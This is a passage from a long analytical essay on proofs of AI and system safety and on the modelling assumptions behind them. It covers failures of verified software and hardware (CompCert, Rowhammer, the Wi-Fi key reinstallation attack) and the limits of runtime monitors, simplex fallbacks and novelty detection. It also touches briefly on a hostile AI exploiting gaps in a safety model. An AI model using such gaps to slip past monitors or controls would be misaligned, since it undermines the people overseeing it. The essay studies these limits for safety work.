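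Omohundro's example of poor safety engineering shows how hard it is to choose a model's level of detail. In 2024, a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. Another reader asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power supplies never fail, but far too large to be practical at the level of particles. Any level in between leaves out some kinds of failure, and physics doesn't determine which ones are safe to leave out. Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent every physical failure but can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

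Dickson adds that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, and that nobody has produced one for any drone now flying. The second claim is a reasonable inference from the absence of a known proof, since a manufacturer that had one would surely advertise it. That absence is weaker evidence that nobody will produce one, because AI has made proofs much easier to find since 2024, though it doesn't supply the missing measurements.

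### The argument from a missing proof

Tegmark and Omohundro infer from Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. The theorem is about first-order logic, which can express "every cell" and "some crate" but can't generalise over sets or properties of things.

Let *T* be a list of axioms and φ a statement. Logicians call any situation in which all the axioms are true a "model" of *T*. The word "structure" will do here instead, to avoid confusion with world models. The theorem is

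if φ is true in every structure that satisfies *T*, then *T* ⊢ φ

where *T* ⊢ φ means that φ has a proof from *T*. Turned round, it becomes

if *T* ⊬ φ, then φ is false in some structure that satisfies *T*

Such a structure is called a countermodel. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from a countermodel to a real violation by adding that even the largest computers have only finitely many states.

If a statement has no proof, and not just no known proof, then it has a countermodel. But the countermodel need not match the real machine. Suppose the only facts about location in the axioms are that the robot is in A and crate 1 is in C. The axioms don't prove that B is clear. In one countermodel, a second crate is in B. In another, "B" and "C" are two names for the same cell, which contains crate 1. If the real B is a separate, empty cell, the statement is true even though it has no proof. A hostile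 AI might be able to make the first countermodel real by pushing a crate into B, but it can't make the second real, because it can't turn two cells into one.

In the earlier notation, a missing proof means that some behaviour in *M*, the set that the world model allows, lies outside *S*, the set that the specification accepts. For this to be a real danger, the behaviour must also belong to *R*, the set of behaviours that can really occur. Tegmark and Omohundro's inference therefore needs the premise

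*M* ⊆ *R*

This is the reverse of *R* ⊆ *M*, the premise a safety proof needs to guarantee that the real system is safe. Both hold only if the model is exact. An over-approximation deliberately includes behaviours that never occur, so it may be impossible to prove a safe system safe in that model.

The appeal to finite computers helps in one case, when a machine has finitely many states and the axioms describe it completely. A program can then examine every state the machine can reach, and either find an unsafe one or produce a record of the search that proves there are none. The inference holds in this case, without needing Gödel's theorem. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes the safety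 of a fixed finite system as decidable, but intractable to check in the worst case.

If a proof has to cover finite systems of every size, finiteness counts against the argument. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure, so no proof system can prove exactly those statements. Suppose some robots are queuing for a charger, and the axioms say only that there is at least one robot and that the robots are in a consistent order, with one of any two ahead of the other. In every finite queue, some robot is last. The axioms don't prove this, because they also allow an endless queue with no last robot, even though no warehouse could hold one. Adding the axiom "there are at most 50 robots" makes it provable that some robot is last.

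Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that nobody can certify a general AI that keeps modifying itself. Omohundro answers such objections by arguing that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. The theorem allows this, since it rules out a method that works for every system but not a proof about a particular one. Such a proof still covers only structures that satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't apply to a warehouse with a worker the model omits.

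Tegmark and Omohundro's argument would be strongest if the model came from physics. With the right laws and the exact starting state of everything relevant, *M* and *R* would coincide, and a missing proof would mean that a violation is possible. If the starting state is partly unknown, the countermodel may begin from a state that the real machine is not in. The argument is still sensible as practical advice. Engineers often can't tell which countermodels are real, so they should treat a missing proof as a warning. If a countermodel has a crate in B, they at least know which cell to inspect.

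### The DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety before allowing certain machines to operate, including those that make DNA to order. The dispute over this example is partly about which list somebody has to complete.

Dickson doubts that such a proof is possible in the near term because DNA can cause harm in many different ways. Dickson argues that a precise prediction, even for viruses alone, would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The argument is convincing about precise predictions, but even a years-long simulation would depend on a closure assumption, namely that the simulated bodies represent everyone who might be exposed.

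Ammann's protein-by-protein check avoids the simulation. It relies on complete lists of the ways into a cell and of the possible harms, but a substance can poison people without infecting anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues include toxic chemicals in their specification for DNA screening. Their entry for the world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which describes a field of study more than a model. Ammann would back up the check with a store of treatments and monitoring for the threats it flags, and accepts that all this is beyond current capabilities.

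Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something more modest, synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". Engineers could come much closer to proving this, because comparing an order with a list is an ordinary computation. But the machine would then treat the list as complete and make any pathogen missing from it.

Omohundro's list of approved sequences avoids this, as long as the biosafety board has anticipated every harmful use of what it approves. But it must also be impossible to trick or force the machine into making anything else. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that such hardware detects every physically possible attack. They suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration, pressure, "etc."

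Physics can help complete a list that ends in "etc." According to Carroll, everyday objects interact only through electromagnetism and gravity, apart from nuclear reactions, so an attacker has no unknown force to use. Engineers would still have to work out every way an attacker could use the known forces against a particular machine.

They would also have to show that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. Dickson expects this to require intensive, continuous physical inspection and, for AI systems, more access to hardware and source code than the leading companies are likely to grant.

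## What has happened when verified systems met conditions outside their models?

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the station was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, a possibility its designers hadn't anticipated.

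Nobody had proved the Thule software correct, so the alarm isn't evidence about verified systems. Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference. Designers first form a model of the problem, then write both the program and its specification in the model's terms. A proof shows only that the program agrees with the specification, which Smith suggested calling "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The designers at Thule had in effect assumed that only missiles could return such an echo, a closure assumption about causes that they would have built into any specification they wrote.

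In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about a program for an abstract machine, because such a machine is a mathematical object. But a program running on a physical machine causes physical events that depend on chips and wires, he said, and only experience can support claims about those. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn it for publishing the article.

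Fetzer is right to distinguish *M* ⊆ *S*, which a verifier can prove, from *R* ⊆ *M*, the claim that the model allows everything that can really happen. But the same distinction applies to any use of mathematics in engineering, and it doesn't show how often verified systems fail in practice, which researchers have since investigated.

### Compilers and distributed systems

A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program does only what the original allows. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and compared the results. If two compilers produce different results for a valid program, at least one is wrong. Over three years they reported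 more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, mistranslated some valid program.

CompCert also mistranslated programs at first, but those errors came from its unverified front end. In another bug, CompCert sometimes generated a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof allowed this because its description of the chip didn't limit the number's size. Planning researchers would call this the qualification problem, since the list of conditions for the instruction to work was incomplete. The CompCert team had relied on the next program in the chain to reject such numbers, and it did.

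After the team fixed these bugs, Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time without finding another mistranslation. They could not say this of any other compiler. A later review, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), also found no bugs in the verified parts. Most of the bugs it did find were in the last step, which writes out the chip's instructions as text.

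In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers have to act as one. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols, which are the difficult part and which the proofs covered. They did find protocol bugs in comparable unverified systems.

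Two of the bugs in the connecting layer came from closure assumptions that failed. Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the real network sometimes does, and duplicates could leave the computers with inconsistent data. In Verdi, a server restarting after a crash tried to open a file of saved data. If it couldn't open the file, the code treated the file as nonexistent, which is a form of negation as failure. But opening a file can also fail because the computer is short of memory, and the server would then carry on without its saved data.

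Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The assumptions were therefore useful for deciding where to test, even though the proofs didn't cover them.

Some later projects state the assumption outright. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, guarantees its results only if the modelled environment includes all possible behaviours of the real one, which is essentially the condition *R* ⊆ *M*. It adds that further proofs could remove the need to trust the operating system, but that no proof can remove the assumptions about what attackers can do.

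The pattern was similar in 2026, when a researcher used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The program was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. According to the summary in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code. The tests also found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other, as the researcher reports on kirancodes.me, was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which compiled Lean programs rely on and which the proofs had assumed works.

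### Memory faults and the frame assumption

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years.

The seL4 team publishes the assumptions behind its proof. The hardware has to work as its manual describes, and nobody may tamper with it. The start-up code and a few hand-written machine instructions have to be correct. Devices other than the processor must not write to memory on their own unless they are trusted. The team also warns that an attacker might learn secrets from how long operations take. Someone who wants to use seL4 in a medical device can check whether each condition holds for that device.

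Proof-carrying code depends on the hardware assumption that an instruction changes only the memory it is supposed to change. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips violate this assumption. The chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and reading one row repeatedly can disturb the charges in neighboring rows. The researchers tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them. As few as 139,000 reads, which take a fraction of a second, were enough.

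In this case the frame assumption itself is false. Reading makes a change that its description doesn't list, and nothing else interferes with the chip.

In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien at Google used the fault, now called Rowhammer, in two attacks. The first targeted Native Client, a Google system for running downloaded programs safely in a browser. Native Client inspected each program before running it and rejected any that contained dangerous instructions. Seaborn and Dullien wrote a program that passed the inspection and then accessed memory repeatedly until bits flipped in its own approved instructions, turning them into ones the inspection would have rejected. The second attack took control of the Linux kernel. Seaborn and Dullien found flipped bits on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested.

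A proof of Native Client's checker would have remained valid throughout, and so would the proof of seL4 on a machine with the same fault, even though their premise about the hardware would have been false.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* that this handshake keeps the key secret and ensures that each side is really talking to the other.

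Twelve years later, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption without contradicting either result. After the third message, the phone installs the key and sets a packet counter to zero. The encryption is safe only if the phone never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. If the phone's reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again, and the phone reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. An attacker within range can cause this by blocking the reply. The phone then repeats counter values, and the attacker can start to decrypt its traffic. Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable because they installed a key consisting entirely of zeros.

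The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone, so both proved properties are still true. But the proof's model had no step for installing a key, so no specification written in its terms could require the phone to install each key only once. The closure on the vocabulary failed, as it did with the warehouse robot's weak platform. Adding more message losses and attackers to the model would not have revealed the flaw.

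Manufacturers fixed the flaw with a simple software change that prevents a key already in use from being reinstalled. In 2020, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger proved the patched protocol secure in a model that does include key installation and counters. They could add these features because Vanhoef and Piessens had shown that both mattered.

### Systems that held up

The researchers were looking for failures, so their studies make verified systems look worse than the full record does. CompCert did better than every ordinary compiler in Yang and colleagues' tests, and the three distributed systems had no known protocol errors.

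The best-known success is HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Ammann points out that its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter. In one exercise, the testers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran its camera. They could crash the camera software but couldn't get from there to the flight controls, which is the kind of separation the proof covered.

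Verified cryptography is also in everyday use. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes HACL*, a verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Microsoft is verifying parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that AI agents write the proofs while people review the formal versions of the published standards.

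Cryptography suits this method unusually well because a public standard already defines the right output for every input. The helicopter's software is less tidy, but its engineers still chose every program on board. Nobody chooses who walks into a warehouse in the same way. The successes are therefore good evidence that proofs work inside a computer, and much weaker evidence about a gatekeeper that has to predict physical events. (How far anyone can turn such a record into a failure rate is a separate problem.)

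### Proofs become cheap

The 20 person-years spent on seL4 come to more than half a working day per line of code, which explains why so few verified systems exist. AI has quickly changed this. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, an early coding agent, could complete many complex steps in machine-checked proofs but needed an expert as "project manager". By September 2026, a Claude model working largely on its own had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

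In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that people already use. For these libraries, engineers had already written fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers converted 239 of these tests into mathematical statements of the form "no input under 64 megabytes makes this program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own checks". Claude then wrote the proofs, and the small kernel of the proof checker Rocq verified them.

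The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The project took a few weeks.

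EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out several conditions on the guarantee. The model contains one program running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V chip, under a version of Linux that behaves as described. The proof also covers only the ways of calling a library that the original tests used. If an application calls the same functions in a different order, or from two threads at once, the proof doesn't apply. The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of bug either, so a library that returns the wrong answer without crashing would pass unless one of the program's own checks caught the mistake.

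Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V's. Compiling one of the 123 libraries for an x86 server produces a different program from the one in the proof, so anyone who treats the library as "verified" there is making an extra assumption about the compiler and the chip.

This gap has begun to close. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, including the standard C library it uses. Leip's team works on compiled code instead of source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

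### ARIA changes course

The same progress led ARIA to reorganise its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to build a gatekeeper and show that it worked in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part.

Shortly before applications for this money closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would more likely than not select no team. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple recounts that new AI models had beaten expectations four or five times in a row, and that the abilities the money was meant to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and they did, putting the £18 million into the programme's tools for writing and checking models and proofs instead.

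ARIA then cancelled a planned call for projects in physical settings and moved most of its applied work to cybersecurity. Another reason for the change, according to its programme page, is that events have falsified one hypothesis behind the physical projects, which was that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. AI-assisted hacking also made secure software more urgent, and results come faster in software than in power grids.

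ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. ARIA's *Funding* page calls for further proposals and requires teams to work in eight-week cycles and let a separate team attack each verified system. Requiring these attacks is sensible given the record, because real attackers don't have to respect the model's assumptions.

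ARIA does not say it made the change because physical world models proved too difficult, and Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still lists water treatment, medical devices and robots that work among people as possible later applications. But the change moves the programme to the area where closure assumptions are easiest to defend. If the eight projects succeed, they will add to the evidence from HACMS and CompCert, but they won't show whether a gatekeeper can safely control a warehouse.

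Interest in verifying the computers that AI runs on is also growing. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report from the same month on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure. Securing a data centre would make an AI system harder to steal or tamper with, but would not settle what effects the system's actions have outside it.

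### Is the model now the weakest part?

Many people who work on verification now think the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an engineer who asked an AI model to formalise a piece of software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that this doesn't yet show the code is correct, and that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Engineers at the company Succinct had a similar experience when Claude checked the mathematics behind one of its products. They report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions and theorem statements, which people had to get right themselves, was harder than producing the proofs.

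A proof checker will reject any nonsense that an AI model writes in a proof, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. But it takes the description of the chip as a premise, so it will accept nonsense there.

However, the studies suggest that the model was the weakest part long before proofs became easy to produce. Only two of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the verification tools, and the bugs found in CompCert were all outside its proof. Easier proofs increase the number of systems with this problem. In 2009 a few dozen experts produced most of the verified software, and they knew its assumptions well. A developer who downloads a library with a 600,000-line proof may never have heard of the assumptions behind it.

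Making proofs easier to produce can also improve the model. Many assumptions about computers could be proved, but the proofs have taken too much work. The seL4 team removed the compiler from its list of assumptions in 2013 by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code, and Anthropic and Leip's team avoided the same assumption from the start. If proofs took much less work, engineers could do the same for the operating system and much of the chip's design. They could also make a model more permissive. Letting any cell in the warehouse become occupied at any moment means redoing every proof about the building, but this matters much less if an AI system can do it overnight.

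Proof can't remove the remaining assumptions, such as what an attacker can do, whether a memory chip keeps its charges and who might walk through the door. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, written for the US Navy, warn that even strong claims about an AI system's behaviour rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may change. People still have to check these assumptions with experiments, inspections and attempts to break the system. AI is making it much cheaper to find security bugs in software, as kirancodes.me notes, but people still have to do the physical checks, such as testing the memory chips and looking under the platform.

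Failures also reveal missing concepts, as the Wi-Fi attack did, and proofs that are easy to produce shorten the time between discovering a flaw and verifying a repair. This works well when a researcher finds the flaw first and manufacturers can patch the devices. If the first sign of a weak platform is an accident, engineers can add floors to the model the same day, but only after someone has been hurt.

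## Can a runtime monitor catch what the model left out?

The warehouse robot's proof doesn't cover a worker who steps into cell B, but a sensor might still detect the worker. The usual reply to gaps in a model is therefore to add a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. For the fallback, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI system. They point out that switching off a moving car's controller would itself be dangerous, so such a system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. They add that developers could approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

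A monitor only has to check that the model allows what has happened so far. This is much easier than establishing *R* ⊆ *M*, the claim that the model allows everything that can happen, but the monitor may detect a mismatch too late to help.

### Deriving the monitor from the model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that derives monitors automatically from a verified model of a physical system. Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller sets the flow *f*, in litres per second, and runs again after at most ε seconds. A negative flow drains the tank. If the tank can hold *m* litres and now contains *x*, the controller may choose any flow with

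−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε

Even at the highest permitted inflow, the tank can't overflow before the controller next runs. A theorem prover can show from this that the tank in the model never overflows. A real valve might leak, so ModelPlex also produces a formula to check during operation. If *x*⁺ is the new reading and *t* is the time since the last one, the main conditions are

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε,  *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*·*t*,  0 ≤ *t* ≤ ε

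The theorem prover also proves that whenever the full formula is true, some run of the model leads from the old reading to the new one.

Suppose a tank holds up to 100 litres and currently contains 98. The controller runs at least every four seconds and may set the inflow to at most 0.5 litres per second. If it sets the inflow to 0.5, the tank should contain 99 litres after two seconds. A reading of 99.5 at that point doesn't fit any run of the model, so the monitor triggers the fallback, which might be to drain the tank. A monitor that only checked the safety condition would not have reacted until the tank overflowed. In practice, the monitor has to allow some slack around the expected level, because the model ignores minor effects.

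Mitsch and Platzer call this check a model monitor and add two others. A controller monitor inspects each command before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden one, such as an inflow of 0.6, with a safe default. A prediction monitor checks whether the system will stay safe even if the model is wrong by a limited amount. If the real flow can exceed the chosen flow by 0.1, an inflow of 0.5 could bring the tank to 100.4 litres within four seconds, so the prediction monitor rejects it.

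Mitsch and Platzer state that safety guarantees are "impossible" if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. In that case, the monitor can still detect a disagreement at the next reading, but the fallback is only a best effort. The method therefore still needs a closure assumption, now a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model between readings.

ModelPlex also samples only the variables that the model's program can change. In its modelling language, "nothing changes unless the hybrid program indicates how" (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). If the warehouse model contains the rule that crates never move, a monitor derived this way will sample the robot's position but not the crate's. A forklift could then carry crate 1 into B without the monitor detecting it. Engineers can easily add the crate's position to the readings,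 but they will only think to do so if they doubt the rule.

Repeated alarms also show engineers that they need a better model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which applies ModelPlex to systems that learn by trial and error, proposes changing the model's equations, the control software and the safety proof together, so that the new model has a valid proof.

### A backup plan in reserve

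The simplex architecture is an older way to organise the handover. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes its three parts. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, which combine computers with physical machinery.) An unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe stands by. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller while the machine can still recover. The module can't wait until the next state would be unsafe, because a moving machine takes time to stop.

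Proving the baseline controller safe in advance is often difficult, so Mehmood and colleagues designed a version that doesn't require it. For the warehouse robot, each cycle of their black-box simplex would work like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command, such as driving on for a tenth of a second.
2. The baseline controller turns this into a longer plan, which starts with the proposed command and then brakes to a stop.
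3. The decision module checks the whole plan in its model. If the robot would stay safe indefinitely, the new plan replaces the one in storage. Otherwise the module keeps the old plan.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the motors and keeps the rest.
5. The robot moves, and the cycle starts again.

If the robot starts with a safe plan in storage and the module never accepts an unsafe one, the robot stays safe whatever the two controllers propose. The proof is by induction. After the robot carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan.

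Mehmood and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated F-16 aircraft flying across a circle towards each other. When neural networks alone chose the evasive turns, two aircraft collided. With black-box simplex, no two came closer than 1,500.5 feet, just above the required 1,500. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a smaller circle. The module switched to its stored plan ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets without colliding.

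These results show that the architecture can make up for bad controllers. They are much weaker evidence that it can make up for bad models, because the decision module uses its own model to judge whether a plan is safe. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their checks assume an accurate model, and note that traditional control theory does too. A margin of half a foot is adequate only in a simulation, although the separation they required was three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. For the robots, they also tried an over-approximation that allowed for small errors in every position and velocity, and the check still took only about two milliseconds. But if the model contains no workers, the module will approve even a backup plan that runs into one.

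### Leaving the operating conditions

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, runtime monitors check whether the world model's assumptions about this domain still hold. If they don't, the car takes backup action, ideally before the problem becomes dangerous. The backup system has a more limited specification and its own world model, which assumes less. For instance, the main system might guarantee that the car obeys every traffic rule as long as the lane markings are visible, while the backup guarantees only a controlled stop but assumes little more than working brakes.

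Automatic emergency braking is a simple version of such a backup. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers can provide strong assurance for it in a very narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. The system needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how the vehicle brakes, and it doesn't need to recognise what is in the way.

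A runtime monitor can brake unnecessarily, which can itself cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest adding an intermediate system that would treat the object as a possible hazard earlier and change lanes.

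A monitor of this kind works from a list of conditions, so it can miss a condition that nobody listed. The list may also differ from the one used in the proof. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that a vehicle's planner, simulations, monitors and safety case may each contain a different version of its operating limits. The vehicle could then leave the conditions that the proof covers while its monitor still reports no violation.

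### Time to stop

A monitor can prevent harm from an unmodeled event only if the event changes something the monitor measures, the alarm leaves enough time to recover, and the fallback is safe under weaker assumptions than the ones that just failed.

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second when a worker steps in front of it. The brakes take effect after 0.25 seconds and slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

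*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres

A worker who appears nearer than that is not protected. If the worker is 1.2 metres away, the monitor detects the disagreement and the fallback starts on time, but the robot still hits the worker at about 1.1 metres per second. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second needs more room, because they cover almost 1.9 metres in the 1.25 seconds the robot takes to stop. The two must therefore be about 3.4 metres apart when the worker appears.

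Designers can use this calculation to set a speed limit before the robot moves. If shelves can hide a worker until the robot is one metre away, a limit of 1.5 metres per second reduces the stopping distance to 0.94 metres, so the robot stops before reaching a stationary worker. The safety argument then no longer depends on the assumption that B stays clear. It depends on the sensors and brakes working, and on people not appearing any closer or walking into the robot's path while it brakes. Engineers can test the equipment and mark out walkways. But the fallback still relies on a model of its own. If oil on the floor halves the deceleration, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 2.5 metres to stop instead of 1.5.

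A monitor might also catch the oil, even if nobody thought of oil when building it. If the wheels are turning at 2 metres per second but the robot is covering only 1.8, the readings don't fit the model, whatever the cause. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which builds on ModelPlex, relies on detecting violations this way, through their physical effects. This is the best argument for using monitors to remedy closed models, since the vocabulary has to include only the effect, not its cause.

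The same monitor can't protect the robot from the weak platform. Cell B is clear, the robot enters it at the predicted speed, and every reading fits the model until the floor gives way. A tilt sensor could raise an alarm at that moment, but braking won't help a falling robot. Even if the floor sagged slowly, stopping might be the wrong response, because the robot should back off the platform.

### Failures that raise no alarm

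In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied plans that go wrong even though every step appears to succeed. They gave six language models 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Some mistakes cause an immediate failure, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. Others cause what Lu and colleagues call a latent failure. For example, a robot slices raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board. No action fails, but the salad is contaminated, and nothing the robot does later can undo that. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained a latent failure.

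Step-by-step feedback can make a robot look much safer to a developer who judges it by its alarms, even as its latent failures increase. When GPT-5.4 received updates from the simulator after each step, under a method called ReAct, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06. Its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and the share of faultless plans fell from 13% to 10%. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback contains no sign of latent failures, and that the actions the model adds when it replans create more opportunities for them.

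A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to predict each step's effects and check for hazards worked better, cutting latent failures to 0.34 per plan. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model ran at high reasoning effort with this prompt and at low effort without it. When Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately, tracking the kitchen's state made no difference to latent failures, while the safety checks alone halved them. The full prompt gives examples of hazards, including raw meat and vegetables on the same cutting board, so at least some of the improvement probably came from people who already knew what could go wrong.

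The benchmark also depends on what its world model includes. It detects the contaminated salad only because its designers included contamination. A simulator that tracked only where things are and whether they are open or closed would have counted the plan as a success. Newer language models may well plan better than those Lu and colleagues tested in March 2026, but that wouldn't give a monitor any way to measure contamination.

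### Recognising the unfamiliar

Perhaps a monitor could look for anything unusual instead of checking particular quantities. Machine-learning researchers call this novelty or anomaly detection. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who has worked on it for years, argues that nobody can guarantee it will work.

A neural network turns each image *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), its representation of the image. A novelty detector compares this list with the lists for familiar images. But the network may give a new object the same representation as a familiar one:

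φ(new) = φ(familiar)

If a representation φ maps a novel input and a familiar one to the same point, any detector that works from φ must give both the same score. A guarantee would therefore require a representation that separates everything novel from everything familiar. To prove that a representation does this, designers would have to know in advance what the novel things look like. Dietterich concludes that safety in an open world can't be proved without assumptions, and has suggested the label "provable safety modulo assumptions".

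Experiments have shown this problem. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reports one in which detectors had to distinguish 20 new kinds of image from the 80 kinds a network had learned. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random new image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two standard methods scored 0.51 and 0.44, and the best method scored 0.72. In other experiments, that same method scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

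Dietterich's explanation is that these networks detect only the absence of familiar features, not novelty itself. A network would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it detects the familiar features and ignores the wings. It might likewise classify a forklift with a long pipe sticking out of its load as an ordinary forklift.

Dietterich expects networks trained on far more data to do better. Even if such a network was never trained on a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, it could still have the features to distinguish one from the objects it was trained on. This should make detectors much more useful, but it doesn't answer the argument, because tests can only use novelties that somebody has thought of.

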